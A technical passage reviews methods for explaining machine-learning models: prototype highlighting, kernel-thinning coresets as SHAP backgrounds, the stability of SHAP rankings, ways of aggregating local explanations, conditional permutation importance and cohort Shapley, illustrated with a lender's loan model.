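Even a well-chosen prototype can be hard to use if it has thirty attributes. *This part looks alike this*, by Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), highlights the attributes that matter both for an instance $x$ and for its nearest prototype $p$. The method computes SHAP values $\phi$ for both, squares them, and divides by their total. It then multiplies the two results for each attribute $l$:

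$$a_l = \frac{\phi_l(x)^2}{\sum_k \phi_k(x)^2} \cdot \frac{\phi_l(p)^2}{\sum_k \phi_k(p)^2},$$

and highlights the attributes for which $a_l$ is above average. For an apple in their example, the paper highlights size, sweetness and ripeness. Applying the formula to the printed SHAP values gives only sweetness and ripeness, however.

They also multiply these products by a constant $\beta$ and add them to the distance that the search for medoids minimises. As written, the formula penalises a prototype for relying on the same attributes as the records it represents. This could make the prototypes more varied, but it seems to work against finding shared attributes. However, they report that similarity in importance tends to rise with $\beta$.

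In the 2025 experiments, the change improved the accuracy of the nearest-prototype classifier in all 18 comparisons. Results were less favourable in the 2026 version, which measures fidelity to the forest and tries two ways of scoring importance. Fidelity rose in 15 comparisons, fell in 15 and stayed the same in six. According to the 2025 abstract, the approach improves users' comprehension, but neither paper includes a test with users, and *Alike Parts* leaves such tests to future work.

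The extra term changed the highlighted attributes for one diabetes patient from glucose alone to glucose, age and family history. Karolczak and Stefanowski consider this a strength of the method because doctors recognise all three as risk factors. But an attribute can matter in medicine without the model using it, as with body mass index in the mortality study.

### Printing the prediction beside the prototype

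Suppose the analyst chooses fifty prototypes from the applications alone and prints the model's decision beside each. The selection is still at step 1, and getting the decisions takes fifty queries, compared with 250,000 for fifty LIME explanations at 5,000 queries each. Every decision is reported correctly. But a reader will probably also conclude that the model treats similar applicants the same way, and neither the prototypes nor the fifty queries support that conclusion.

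For example, a lender's model refused one prototype, who earns 24,000, and approved another, who earns 34,000 and is otherwise alike. An applicant earning 29,500 is closer to the second and might expect approval, but the model refuses him because its threshold is 30,000. The prototypes describe the lender's customers adequately, but they are misleading about the model because its threshold is not halfway between them.

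*Overlooked and Underutilized* suggests that prototypes can confirm that a model is interpolating between known examples instead of relying on spurious correlations. Prototypes chosen from the data alone cannot do this, because the same records would be chosen whether the model decided by postcode or at random. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend taking similarity from the model's internal states, which would at least make the selection depend on the model. *TraNCE* (2025), which explains image networks, does this by applying the MMD-critic objective to a network's feature maps. Both approaches select examples at step 5, so the selection is no longer independent of the model.

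An analyst who wants to stay at step 1 can instead test the reader's conclusion. She takes a few hundred applicants who are not prototypes, finds the nearest prototype for each using a distance that a reader could roughly judge by eye, and counts how often the model gives both the same decision, which takes one query per applicant. If agreement is high, the prototypes are a reasonable guide to the model for ordinary borrowers. If it is low, she can still use the prototypes to show who applies for loans.

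Real prototypes also pose a privacy risk. *Overlooked and Underutilized* warns that publishing actual medical or financial records could allow others to identify the people in them, and proposes synthetic prototypes with formal privacy guarantees. These would lack the main advantage of medoids, which is that they are actual records, and the model's decision about an invented applicant may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

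Criticisms are unusual in the data, but the model does not necessarily get them wrong. They can still lead the analyst to query the model about cases she would not have thought to check. If her distance measure gives enough weight to employment type, one of the criticisms might be a self-employed 23-year-old with a good income and little debt. Seeing "refused" beside that application would give her a reason to query the model about the other twenty-nine.

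## Compressing a dataset before computing an explanation

People read prototypes and criticisms, but an explanation method also uses records that the software only averages over. For these, the analyst wants a coreset, a small subset whose averages are nearly the same as the full dataset's but take much less computation.

### Why explanations use subsets

Suppose the lender's analyst uses all 50,000 past applications as background data for SHAP. Each coalition then takes 50,000 queries, so an explanation with 1,024 coalitions takes about 51 million. A background of 100 records reduces this to about 100,000. Some explainers in the SHAP library automatically draw 100 records at random from any larger background.

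Other methods have the same problem. A feature-effect plot shows how the average prediction changes with one attribute. To draw one for income, the analyst sets every applicant's income to the same value, queries the model on all the altered applications, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for perhaps 100 values takes five million queries. SAGE, a global method related to SHAP, credits each attribute according to how much it reduces the model's prediction error. Its developers used 512 background records for three of their five datasets.

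These methods differ in whether they need background data, foreground data (the records being averaged) or both. Explaining one refusal requires only background data. A feature-effect plot averages over foreground records. SAGE needs both, plus the true labels of the foreground records to measure the model's errors.

A random sample is the usual choice for either purpose, but its accuracy improves slowly as it grows. If individual results have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an average over $m$ random records has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. For example, if the model approves 60% of applicants, the approval rate in a sample of 100 is typically off by 4.9 percentage points. Reducing that error to 0.49 points requires a sample of 10,000, which is a hundred times as many records.

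Researchers often choose a size by trying several. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute, compared backgrounds of 50 to 200 records and adopted 200 because the results hardly differed from those with 150. But it compared average importance over a whole test set, which can stay steady while individual explanations change. For foreground data, *φ-Table* (2025) found that global SHAP rankings from samples of 50 to 300 records were already close to a reference ranking from at most 600. This suggests that a few hundred foreground records may be enough for an analyst who wants only a global ranking.

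### Kernel thinning

Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Kernel Thinning*, introduced a way to choose records that represent a dataset better than a random sample of the same size. It aims for a low maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the coreset and the full dataset, and works as follows:

1. Take the records two at a time and send one of each pair to each half of the dataset. The choice is random but favours the assignment that makes the halves more alike.
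2. Split each half again in the same way until the pieces are small enough. After $r$ rounds there are $2^r$ candidate coresets.
3. Keep the candidate with the lowest MMD from the full dataset, after comparing it with a simple baseline such as every tenth record.
4. Go through the chosen coreset one record at a time, replacing each with whichever record in the dataset gives the lowest MMD.

*Generalized Kernel Thinning* (2021) describes the last two steps in detail. With 65,536 records, eight rounds of halving produce 256 candidate subsets of 256 records each.

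The four applicants from the previous section, who earn 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 80,000, show how a single halving works. Suppose the procedure splits the first pair by putting 10,000 in half A and 20,000 in half B. If it then puts 30,000 in A and 80,000 in B, each half has a squared MMD of 0.133 from the full group. Swapping 30,000 and 80,000 gives 0.242, so the procedure favours the first assignment. The two halves are always equally far from the full group because any excess in one is matched by an equal shortage in the other. By this measure, 10,000 and 30,000 represent the group as well as 20,000 and 80,000 do, although they leave out the only high earner.

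In theory, kernel thinning is much more accurate than random sampling. For $n$ records, a random sample of $\sqrt{n}$ has an MMD from the population of order $n^{-1/4}$. A kernel thinning coreset of the same size has an MMD of order $n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log n}$ if the attributes have a limited range. For 50,000 applications and a coreset of 224, these rates give 0.067 and 0.015, ignoring constants that depend on the number of attributes. A random sample would need several thousand records to reach 0.015.

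Those constants could matter a lot. For attributes without a fixed range, the guarantee includes a factor of $(\log n)^{(d+1)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of attributes. With ten attributes and 50,000 records, that factor is nearly half a million, so the guarantee is worthless at this size. Dwivedi and Mackey also cite a limit that applies to every possible method. For common kernels, no method that chooses $\sqrt{n}$ records can guarantee, on every dataset, an error of lower order than the smaller of $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $n^{-1/4}$. Once $d$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}$, the smaller is $n^{-1/4}$, which is the rate for random sampling.

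They also point out that the guarantees for MMD-critic and ProtoDash allow a squared MMD of about a third of the average similarity between records, no matter how many records there are. The guarantees therefore don't imply that the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

Kernel thinning takes time proportional to $n^2$ for $n$ records. *Distribution Compression in Near-linear Time* (2021) describes a faster version, Compress++. It first uses quick, slightly less accurate halving to reduce the data to $2^g\sqrt{n}$ records, then thins those carefully to $\sqrt{n}$. With $g = 4$, it would cut 65,536 records to 4,096 and then to 256.

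### Compress then explain, and its two bounds

Baniecki and colleagues compress the data with Compress++ and give the compressed set, instead of a random sample, to an ordinary explainer. They call this "compress then explain". Compressing 20,000 records to 128 takes less than a second. If all the attributes are numerical, the selection is at step 1 on the scale of access. If some are categorical, they replace each category with the average outcome of its members, which uses true labels and moves the selection to step 2.

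They justify the method with two propositions. Let $q$ be the full dataset and $\tilde q$ the coreset, and let $v(S)$ be SHAP's output for a coalition $S$, averaged over one or the other. The first proposition is

$$|v_q(S) - v_{\tilde q}(S)| \le C_f \cdot \text{MMD}(q, \tilde q),$$

where $C_f$ is the largest absolute output of the model $f$. The second is the same for a global explanation $G$, with a constant $C_g$ that bounds the size of the local explanations:

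$$\lVert G(q) - G(\tilde q) \rVert_2 \le C_g \cdot \text{MMD}(q, \tilde q).$$

The proof of the first begins by smoothing each set of records into a density, $p$ or $\tilde p$, by replacing every record with a small bell curve. The difference between the two outputs is then an integral over the absent attributes $z$, to which they apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\left(\int f(x_S, z)\,[p(z) - \tilde p(z)]\,dz\right)^2 \le \int f(x_S, z)^2\,dz \;\int [p(z) - \tilde p(z)]^2\,dz.$$

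The last integral is the squared MMD between the smoothed densities. Baniecki and colleagues replace the other one, $\int f^2$, with $C_f^2$. Because $C_f$ bounds $f$ and not its integral, this is guaranteed to work only if the region has a volume of at most 1. For example, if a model gives every conceivable applicant at least a 1% chance of approval, $\int f^2$ over all real values is infinite. The constant should be the $L_2$ norm of the model, $\left(\int f^2\right)^{1/2}$, not its maximum. The original constant would be correct if every attribute lay between 0 and 1 and both densities were zero outside that range. This is roughly the case for the five datasets in their main experiment, although the bell curves extend beyond the range. The proof of the second proposition has the same gap, and its constant should be the $L_2$ norm of the local explanation.

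More seriously, SHAP uses the actual records, not smoothed ones. Suppose half the lender's applicants earn 29,990, the other half earn 30,010, and the model approves anyone who earns at least 30,000. It then approves half the applicants in the full dataset but none in a coreset drawn entirely from the lower-earning half, so the error is 0.5. Yet with the same kernel as before, the coreset's MMD from the full dataset is only about 0.001. Since the model's largest output is 1, the first proposition would limit the error to 0.001.

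For actual records, the definition of the MMD gives a correct bound directly:

$$|v_q(S) - v_{\tilde q}(S)| \le \lVert f(x_S, \cdot) \rVert_{\mathcal{H}} \cdot \text{MMD}(q, \tilde q).$$

The norm is that of the kernel's class of functions $\mathcal{H}$, and it grows as the model's output changes more sharply. With a Gaussian kernel, models whose output jumps at a threshold, such as decision trees and boosted trees, are outside the class, so no finite constant works in the bound. The bound is most useful for smooth neural networks, but an analyst who cannot see inside the model cannot easily calculate the norm.

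A correct worst-case bound limits the error of compression, but it doesn't show that a random sample would have done worse for this model and this applicant. It also does little to establish the order of the attributes. A SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two coalition outputs, so its error is at most twice the largest error in those outputs. If that limit is 0.01, two attributes with values of 0.050 and 0.055 can still swap places.

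### How much compression helps

Baniecki and colleagues tested the method on neural networks for five datasets from OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanation methods. They measured the average absolute difference between each explanation and a reference computed from the full validation set. For large datasets, they limited the reference to 20 times the size of the compressed set. They repeated each experiment 33 times. The table gives results for one version each of SHAP and SAGE, with standard deviations after ±. The errors are rescaled, so they are comparable only within a row.

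| Dataset | Records before compression | SHAP error, random | SHAP error, compressed | Reduction, SHAP | Reduction, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9,045 | 73 ± 14 | 58 ± 6 | 21% | 37% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 1,235 | 11 ± 4 | 6 ± 2 | 45% | 38% |
| Synthetic data | 1,250 | 15 ± 2 | 11 ± 1 | 27% | 42% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 20,442 | 25 ± 5 | 17 ± 3 | 32% | 40% |
| HELOC (home credit) | 1,975 | 72 ± 13 | 48 ± 6 | 33% | 21% |

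Across all the versions tested, compression reduced the error by 20% to 45% and roughly halved its variability. Explanations computed from the compressed data also identified the most important attributes more accurately.

They then extended the comparison to 48 pairs of datasets and models. Thirty of the models were boosted trees, which they explained with SHAP, SAGE and feature-effect plots. The other 18 were neural networks, explained with a gradient-based method. Random sampling generally needed two to three times as many records as compression to reach the same error. This agrees with the table, since cutting a random sample's error by 40% would take about 2.8 times as many records.

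That is a useful saving for less than a second of work, but it is far smaller than the theory might suggest. The rates for bounded data imply that a few hundred thinned records could do as well as several thousand random ones. The sharp thresholds in tree models may explain some of the gap. Some versions of SHAP also sample coalitions, which adds error that a better background does not remove.

The gains were smaller on average when Baniecki and colleagues compressed SAGE's foreground data as well as its background. SAGE depends on the true labels, and the compression uses only the attributes. If two applicants are nearly identical but one repaid and the other defaulted, the compression treats them as interchangeable, although they affect SAGE differently. Baniecki and colleagues suggest balancing the coreset by outcome, which would put the selection at step 2.

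They also tried k-medoids, with each medoid counted once. It did not consistently represent the distributions better than random sampling, and it often led to larger errors in the explanations. One medoid may represent 2,000 ordinary applicants and another only 20 unusual ones, so giving them the same weight distorts the averages.

Compression does not solve the problem of rare groups. In a coreset of 224 records, each record has a weight of 0.45%, while the thirty young self-employed applicants make up 0.06% of the file. Including even one of them would overstate the group's share sevenfold, so an accurate coreset will usually leave them all out. This has little effect on a background average, but it matters much more if the analyst uses the coreset to decide whose predictions to explain.

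### Text and images

For text and images, Baniecki and colleagues compress numbers computed by a neural network. They represent each of 25,000 film reviews by 768 numbers from the last layer of a language model, and each of 50,000 photographs by 512 numbers from an image network. In one experiment, they explain the same language model they used to choose the reviews. That selection is at step 5, so it is not model-independent.

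In that experiment, they averaged LIME explanations of the chosen reviews to find the words that mattered most overall. They kept eight times as many reviews as usual because rare words were distorting the results. Even so, in their example, the random sample had no review containing "superbly", and the compressed sample had none containing "disgrace".

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2024), in *Deep Model Interpretation with Limited Data*, also select images at step 5. They take a network's activations for each image, choose 5% to 50% of the images in each class, and use this subset to identify the internal features the network relies on. Smaller subsets often gave features similar to those from the full dataset, but random selection did about as well as their two more elaborate methods.

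They also found that a coreset chosen with one network's activations worked well for interpreting two others. An analyst could therefore use a public network to choose images for studying a private one, and the selection would not depend on the private model. But random images worked nearly as well, so the result may only show that many different subsets are adequate.

### Rankings that still change

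A 30% smaller error does not necessarily make an applicant's explanation more consistent. Hwang and colleagues, whose study of repeated SHAP runs supplied the example of Alice, tested compression among other methods on four datasets and five types of model. For each person, they kept the model fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time choosing 100 background records with a different random seed. They compared all ten pairs of runs.

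This table shows how often the top attribute differed between two runs for one type of neural network:

| Dataset | People explained | Random background | Compressed background |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 32.0% |

Compression helped on the largest dataset, but the top attribute still changed in nearly a third of comparisons. On the two small datasets, it did slightly worse than random sampling, by margins that could easily be due to chance. For Alice, who was in the German Credit data, no attribute ranked in the top three in more than three of five runs with random backgrounds.

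These results are compatible with those of Baniecki and colleagues, who mostly measured the size of errors, because a small error can reorder attributes that have similar SHAP values. Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between explanations, and it almost never exceeded their threshold for substantial disagreement. An analyst who checked only that distance would conclude that the explanations were stable.

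A larger background reduces disagreement between runs but takes more computation. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three attributes changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 random records and 19% with 1,600. On German Credit, some disagreement remained even when every run used the full training set as background. Its 16 attributes form 65,536 coalitions, and the software sampled only 1,024 of them. Compressing the background cannot remove the variation this sampling causes. On Diabetes, which has eight attributes, the software could use every coalition, and disagreement between runs with the full background was close to zero.

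They also tested sampling stratified by the model's predictions, which sorts the training records into five groups by predicted probability and draws 20 from each. This puts the selection at step 3. It did not solve the problem. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three attributes changed in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and on whether the background was random, compressed or stratified. Stratifying makes the background's average prediction more accurate, but SHAP mostly queries the model on mixtures of an applicant and a background record. Two background records with the same prediction can give very different predictions once half their attributes are replaced with the applicant's.

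### Cluster centres as a background

K-means backgrounds gave much more consistent explanations from run to run. Hwang and colleagues also compared each explanation with a reference that used the full training set as background, and on Give Me Some Credit the k-means explanations were furthest from it. Their average distance was 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the model, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for random records and 0.006 to 0.009 for compressed ones. For a decision tree, the top three attributes differed substantially from the reference in 89% of comparisons with k-means, 16% with compression and 6% with random sampling.

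The distances for neural networks are less reliable because some of the sampled and reference runs gave different model outputs for the same person. The decision tree does not have this problem, and compression did worse than random sampling on it. The tree's sharp thresholds may be the reason, as in the example of applicants on either side of 30,000, but one tree on one dataset is not much evidence.

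K-means does poorly for a simpler reason. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000, and a cluster contains two applicants who earn 20,000 and 36,000. The model approves one of the two but refuses the cluster's centre, which has an income of 28,000. Each run finds similar centres and repeats the error. Weighting the centres by cluster size, as one version of SHAP does, would not correct it.

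Yin, Liu and Wang (2026), in *EMS Coreset*, try to improve on k-means with a method based on optimal transport. They start from a known bias in k-means. If the data have density $p$ in $d$ dimensions and there are many centres, the density of the centres is proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$. If income is the only attribute, for example, an income band eight times as crowded as another gets only twice as many centres. If all centres count equally, the crowded band looks much rarer than it is.

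Their method gives each point $y_j$ in the coreset a weight $\omega_j$ and repeats two steps. It first divides every record $x$ among the points, with nearer and heavier points taking larger shares:

$$T_j(x) = \frac{\omega_j\, e^{-\lVert x - y_j \rVert^2/\lambda}}{\sum_l \omega_l\, e^{-\lVert x - y_l \rVert^2/\lambda}}.$$

The method then moves each point to the average of the records assigned to it, weighted by these shares, and sets the point's weight to the fraction of the data assigned to it. The result is called a Sinkhorn coreset, after the algorithm typically used for this form of optimal transport. When $\lambda$ falls to zero, each record is assigned entirely to one point, as in k-means. The method uses only the inputs (step 1), but its points are averages, so they may not correspond to real people.

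They tested coresets of 64 points as SHAP backgrounds for boosted trees on two datasets, using the full training set as the reference. The base value in the table is the average prediction over the background.

| Method | Census, mean SHAP error | Census, base value error | Diabetes, mean SHAP error | Diabetes, base value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.0051 | 0.033 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
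| New method, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.0081 | 0.037 | 1.43 | 2.17 |
| K-means, equal weights | 0.0058 | 0.043 | 1.39 | 10.75 |
| Earlier Sinkhorn method, equal weights | 0.0055 | 0.010 | 1.44 | 5.24 |

The new method with $\lambda = 0.01$ has the lowest mean error on both datasets. Its lead on Census is small, however, and k-means has a smaller worst error there. Yin and colleagues attribute the new method's results to the weights and the sharing of records between points. But the version with $\lambda = 0$ also uses weights, and it has a higher mean error than equally weighted k-means on both datasets. The weights may help mainly with the base value. The SHAP results include neither a random sample nor kernel thinning, so they do not show whether an analyst should prefer the new method to either.

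### Stability, accuracy and the choice of reference

An analyst can make any of these backgrounds stable by drawing it once and using it for every run. The top attribute will then no longer change because of a new draw, but the explanation will be no more accurate. If her 100 records happen to include too many high earners, every explanation will have the same bias, and rerunning the software will not reveal it.

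To check accuracy, she has to compare her explanations with a better estimate. She could recompute the explanations for 20 applicants with 5,000 background records, using about five million queries per applicant. If the top attributes match, the smaller background is probably good enough for ordinary cases. If they don't, she could use a larger background or report attributes with similar values as tied.

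Accuracy also depends on choosing the right background to approximate. Hwang and colleagues treat the background as part of the question that SHAP answers, so an explanation computed from k-means centres may correctly answer a different question. That is fair as a matter of definition, but a lender would rarely have a reason to compare an applicant with cluster centres that may not match any real person. A lender is more likely to choose between all past applicants and only the successful ones, a choice that changed the SHAP values in the first section's example. Kernel thinning could compress either group accurately, but the analyst has to decide which comparison the applicant needs.

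She also has to decide which period the records should come from. *RelShap* observes that SHAP methods usually take their background from the training data, although people use them to explain new cases. If incomes have risen since the lender trained its model, an applicant earning 32,000 may be above average for the training data but below average for this month's applicants. Income could then count in the applicant's favour with one background and against them with the other, and even a perfect coreset of the training data would not show the difference.

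## Grouping records and combining their explanations

An analyst who has explained thousands of the lender's decisions still has to combine the explanations before she can describe the model as a whole. For a group $A$ of applicants, a summary of attribute $j$ usually has the form

$$G_j(A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h(W_{ij}),$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the LIME weight or SHAP value of attribute $j$ for applicant $i$. The function $h$ may leave this number as it is, drop its sign or square it. The analyst has to choose both $h$ and the group. She can draw the groups from the data alone (step 1 on the scale), even though the numbers she averages come from the model.

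### Totals and averages of LIME weights

SP-LIME's importance score, $I_j$, is the square root of a total, so an attribute can score highly just by appearing in many explanations. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, doubted that this makes sense for text, where words like "the" appear in almost every document. They proposed two alternatives. One averages the size of a word's weight over the documents in which it has a weight:

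$$I^{\text{avg}}_j = \frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{|\{i : W_{ij} \neq 0\}|}.$$

The other, the homogeneity-weighted score, lowers a word's importance if the word matters a little to many classes. If $S_c$ is the set of documents that the model puts in class $c$, the score is

$$p_{cj} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_c} |W_{ij}|}}{\sum_{b} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_b} |W_{ij}|}}, \qquad H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj} \log p_{cj}, \qquad I^{\text{hom}}_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j.$$

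The entropy $H_j$ is zero for a word that matters to only one class and highest for a word that matters equally to all of them.

Suppose a model sorts posts into 20 newsgroups. LIME gives "the" a weight of 0.01 in 400 posts, 20 from each group, and "goalie" a weight of 0.5 in four posts, all about hockey.

| | "the" | "goalie" |
|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME's importance | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average importance | 0.01 | 0.5 |
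| Homogeneity-weighted importance | 0 | 1.41 |

Only SP-LIME's score ranks "the" first. The average can also mislead, because it can understate a word that the model relies on heavily for only one class. If "drive" has a weight of 0.5 in ten posts about computer hardware and 0.02 in 90 other posts, its average weight is only 0.068.

To compare the scores, van der Linden and colleagues trained one network to label 3,000 review sentences as positive or negative and another to sort about 20,000 newsgroup posts. They deleted words from each test document in order of global importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. With SP-LIME's score, the probability fell only slightly faster than with random deletions, and deleting the first few words made no more difference than deleting random ones. Both alternatives did much better, with the average slightly ahead on reviews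 and the homogeneity-weighted score clearly ahead on newsgroups, where words like "drive" are more of a problem.

Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the choice of aggregation matters, and the gap is large enough to support that. But the test probably favours the average, because they deleted words from the same documents whose explanations they had combined. If a word occurs in only one document, its average importance is its LIME weight in that document, so the "global" ranking is partly a local explanation of the document they are testing.

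Frequency matters less in a loan file, since every applicant has an income and a debt ratio. It still matters somewhat, because LIME usually limits the number of non-zero weights. An attribute with large weights in ten explanations out of 5,000 could rank first by average weight and near the bottom by total weight, so the analyst should report both each attribute's average and how often it appears.

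### Opposite effects with the same average

SHAP's software ranks attributes by their average absolute SHAP value. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten experienced users of interpretability tools for *Summarize with Caution*, and all ten used such rankings somewhere in their work.

Such a ranking can hide a lot. Suppose the analyst explains a set of refused applicants against a background of approved ones, and half of the refused applicants are under 40:

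| | SHAP value of debt ratio | SHAP value of employment type |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants under 40 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Applicants aged 40 or over | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Average size | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average with signs | −0.2 | 0 |
| Range | 0 | 0.4 |

The usual ranking ignores signs, so the two attributes tie, even though debt ratio counts against everyone while employment type helps half the people and hurts the other half. Keeping the signs would be no better by itself, because the opposite effects of employment type would cancel out and it would appear not to matter.

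Okeson and colleagues suggest looking at several summaries of an attribute's SHAP values together. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest values, and the typical range leaves out the top and bottom 5%. The "frequency in the top three" is the share of people for whom the attribute is among the three most important. In a model that predicts whether people earn at least $50,000, capital gains had a larger average than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but were in the top three for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range, because a few people had exceptionally large losses.

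Seven of the ten users then examined a model with the usual ranking and again with all four. Five of them looked for attributes on which the rankings disagreed, to find bugs or unexpected behaviour. One noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped values. As Okeson and colleagues had hoped, participants became less certain that they understood the model, but they worried about how long comparing rankings would take at work. The study did not check whether their conclusions were correct. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so they may have noticed more with all four partly because they were looking a second time.

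A wide range tells the analyst that employment type affects people differently, but not which people. For that she needs groups.

### Shuffling an attribute within groups

Permutation importance, a common global measure, is found by shuffling one attribute among the records, querying the model on the altered records and measuring how much its error grows. Shuffling ignores relations among attributes, so a 22-year-old may receive somebody else's 35 years of work experience. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2020) gives other examples of impossible records, such as a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic. A model cannot learn sensible predictions for such records from real data, and its outputs for them can distort the explanation.

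SHAP has the same problem when it fills in absent attributes independently of the known ones. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, do this by default.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*, avoid most impossible records by shuffling within groups, which they call conditional subgroups. For attribute $j$, the procedure is:

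1. Fit a decision tree to the training data that predicts attribute $j$ from all the other attributes.
2. Run the test records through the tree. Each leaf is a group.
3. Shuffle attribute $j$ within each leaf, query the model on the altered records, and calculate the increase in error, $\text{PFI}_j^k$, for leaf $k$.
4. Average the results over the leaves, weighting each by its number of records $n_k$:

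$$\text{cs-PFI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k\, \text{PFI}_j^k.$$

Suppose four applicants aged 22, 24, 60 and 62 have 1, 3, 35 and 40 years of experience, respectively. A tree that predicts experience from age would group the younger two together and the older two together. The 22-year-old could then receive 3 years of experience, but not 35 or 40.

The tree uses neither the model nor the true outcomes, so the grouping is at step 1. The error calculation uses both, and it needs as many model queries as ordinary shuffling does. If the model ignores an attribute, shuffling that attribute changes no predictions and its importance is exactly zero, so the analyst still learns what the model responds to even though the groups come from the data.

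In one application, Molnar and colleagues explained a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Ordinary shuffling ranked temperature and year as the most important attributes. Temperature mattered less when they shuffled it within groups based on season and humidity, since the season already gives a good idea of the temperature. The results for each group were more informative than the average, because they showed that temperature mattered in spring, autumn and winter but made no difference on humid summer days.

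They also simulated data for which they could calculate the correct conditional importance of an attribute. This table shows the mean squared error of each method with 3,000 records and ten attributes:

| How the attribute depends on the others | Groups from regression trees | Groups from transformation trees | Imputation | Knockoffs | Ordinary shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
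| Linearly on one | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 37.40 |
| Non-linearly on two | 1.18 | 1.00 | 144.77 | 626.80 | 1,156.32 |
| Linearly on nine | 1,031.83 | 900.68 | 140.98 | 810.78 | 1,548.37 |

Regression trees split records into groups with different averages, while transformation trees can also detect other differences, such as in spread. Imputation predicts the attribute from the others and adds a random error. Knockoffs are artificial copies of an attribute, designed to preserve its relations with the other attributes.

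Grouping works very well when the attribute depends on one or two others. It works badly when the attribute depends on nine, because a tree needs many splits to approximate that many linear relations, and Molnar and colleagues recommend imputation in that case. Ordinary shuffling is not designed to estimate conditional importance, so it was bound to do badly in every row but the first.

A test on 42 real datasets used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how far each method's altered records departed from the original distribution. Groups from transformation trees had the best average rank, at 3.51, followed by knockoffs at 3.70. Ordinary shuffling had an average rank of 6.82. Trees with three or four levels did almost as well as fully grown ones, and they produce few enough groups that people can still read the rules defining them.

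*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out that the method assumes the data can be separated into groups, and that if two attributes rise together smoothly, some correlation will remain within every group. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) adds that each group needs enough records and that the method has no built-in test of whether an importance differs from zero.

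Conditional importance also measures something different from ordinary importance. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains that a model can rely heavily on two strongly dependent attributes even though both have low conditional importance, because each contains most of the other's information. If the lender's model relies on both salary and total income, within-group shuffling may suggest that it could do without either. This can help in deciding which data to collect, but it doesn't mean that the model ignores income.

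Grouping records can also improve feature-effect plots. Molnar and colleagues simulated data with two correlated attributes, only the first of which affects the outcome. If we plot the average prediction for the records with each value of the second attribute, the plot rises, as if that attribute mattered. Separate plots for each group are correctly flat, and they lie at different heights because the groups differ in the first attribute.

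### Cohort Shapley: only real records

Cohort Shapley, the method that Mase and colleagues propose, never alters a record at all. To explain the prediction for a target applicant $t$, it looks at cohorts of real people who resemble the target. For a set $S$ of attributes, the cohort $C_{t,S}$ contains everyone similar to the target on all the attributes in $S$, whatever their other attributes. The value of $S$ is the cohort's average prediction minus the overall average:

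$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|C_{t,S}|}\sum_{i \in C_{t,S}} f(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i).$$

The method then applies the same Shapley formula as SHAP. For example, for records with two yes-or-no attributes, the model might predict 10 for the target (1,1), 6 for (1,0), 4 for (0,1) and 0 for (0,0).

| Attributes that must match | Cohort | Average prediction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 5 | 0 |
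| First | (1,1), (1,0) | 8 | 3 |
| Second | (1,1), (0,1) | 7 | 2 |
| Both | (1,1) | 10 | 5 |

Matching on the first attribute raises the average by 3 whether it is matched first (from 5 to 8) or second (from 7 to 10), so its Shapley value is 3. Matching on the second attribute raises the average by 2 in either order, so its Shapley value is 2. The two values add up to 5, the difference between the target's prediction of 10 and the average of 5 before any matching.

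These steps used only the four recorded predictions. An analyst who has a file of past decisions and cannot query the model could therefore use cohort Shapley but not LIME or SHAP. The cohorts depend only on the inputs (step 1).

However, the method cannot distinguish an attribute that the model uses from one that is only correlated with it. Suppose the file contains only two copies each of (1,1) and (0,0), and the model predicts 10 when the first attribute is 1 and 0 otherwise. For the record (1,1), matching on either attribute gives an average prediction of 10, so each attribute gets a credit of 2.5, although the model ignores the second. Filling in absent attributes independently, as SHAP does, would give the first attribute 5 and the second 0.

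Mase and colleagues compared cohort Shapley with a version of SHAP that uses a single average area as background, using a model of house prices in 506 areas around Boston. For one area, this version of SHAP ranked crime as the most important attribute, while cohort Shapley ranked it among the least important. The SHAP calculation included the model's prediction for an invented area that was unlike any in the data. That prediction was 14.17, compared with 28.38 for the real area. Mase and colleagues suspect that this unreliable prediction inflated the importance of crime.

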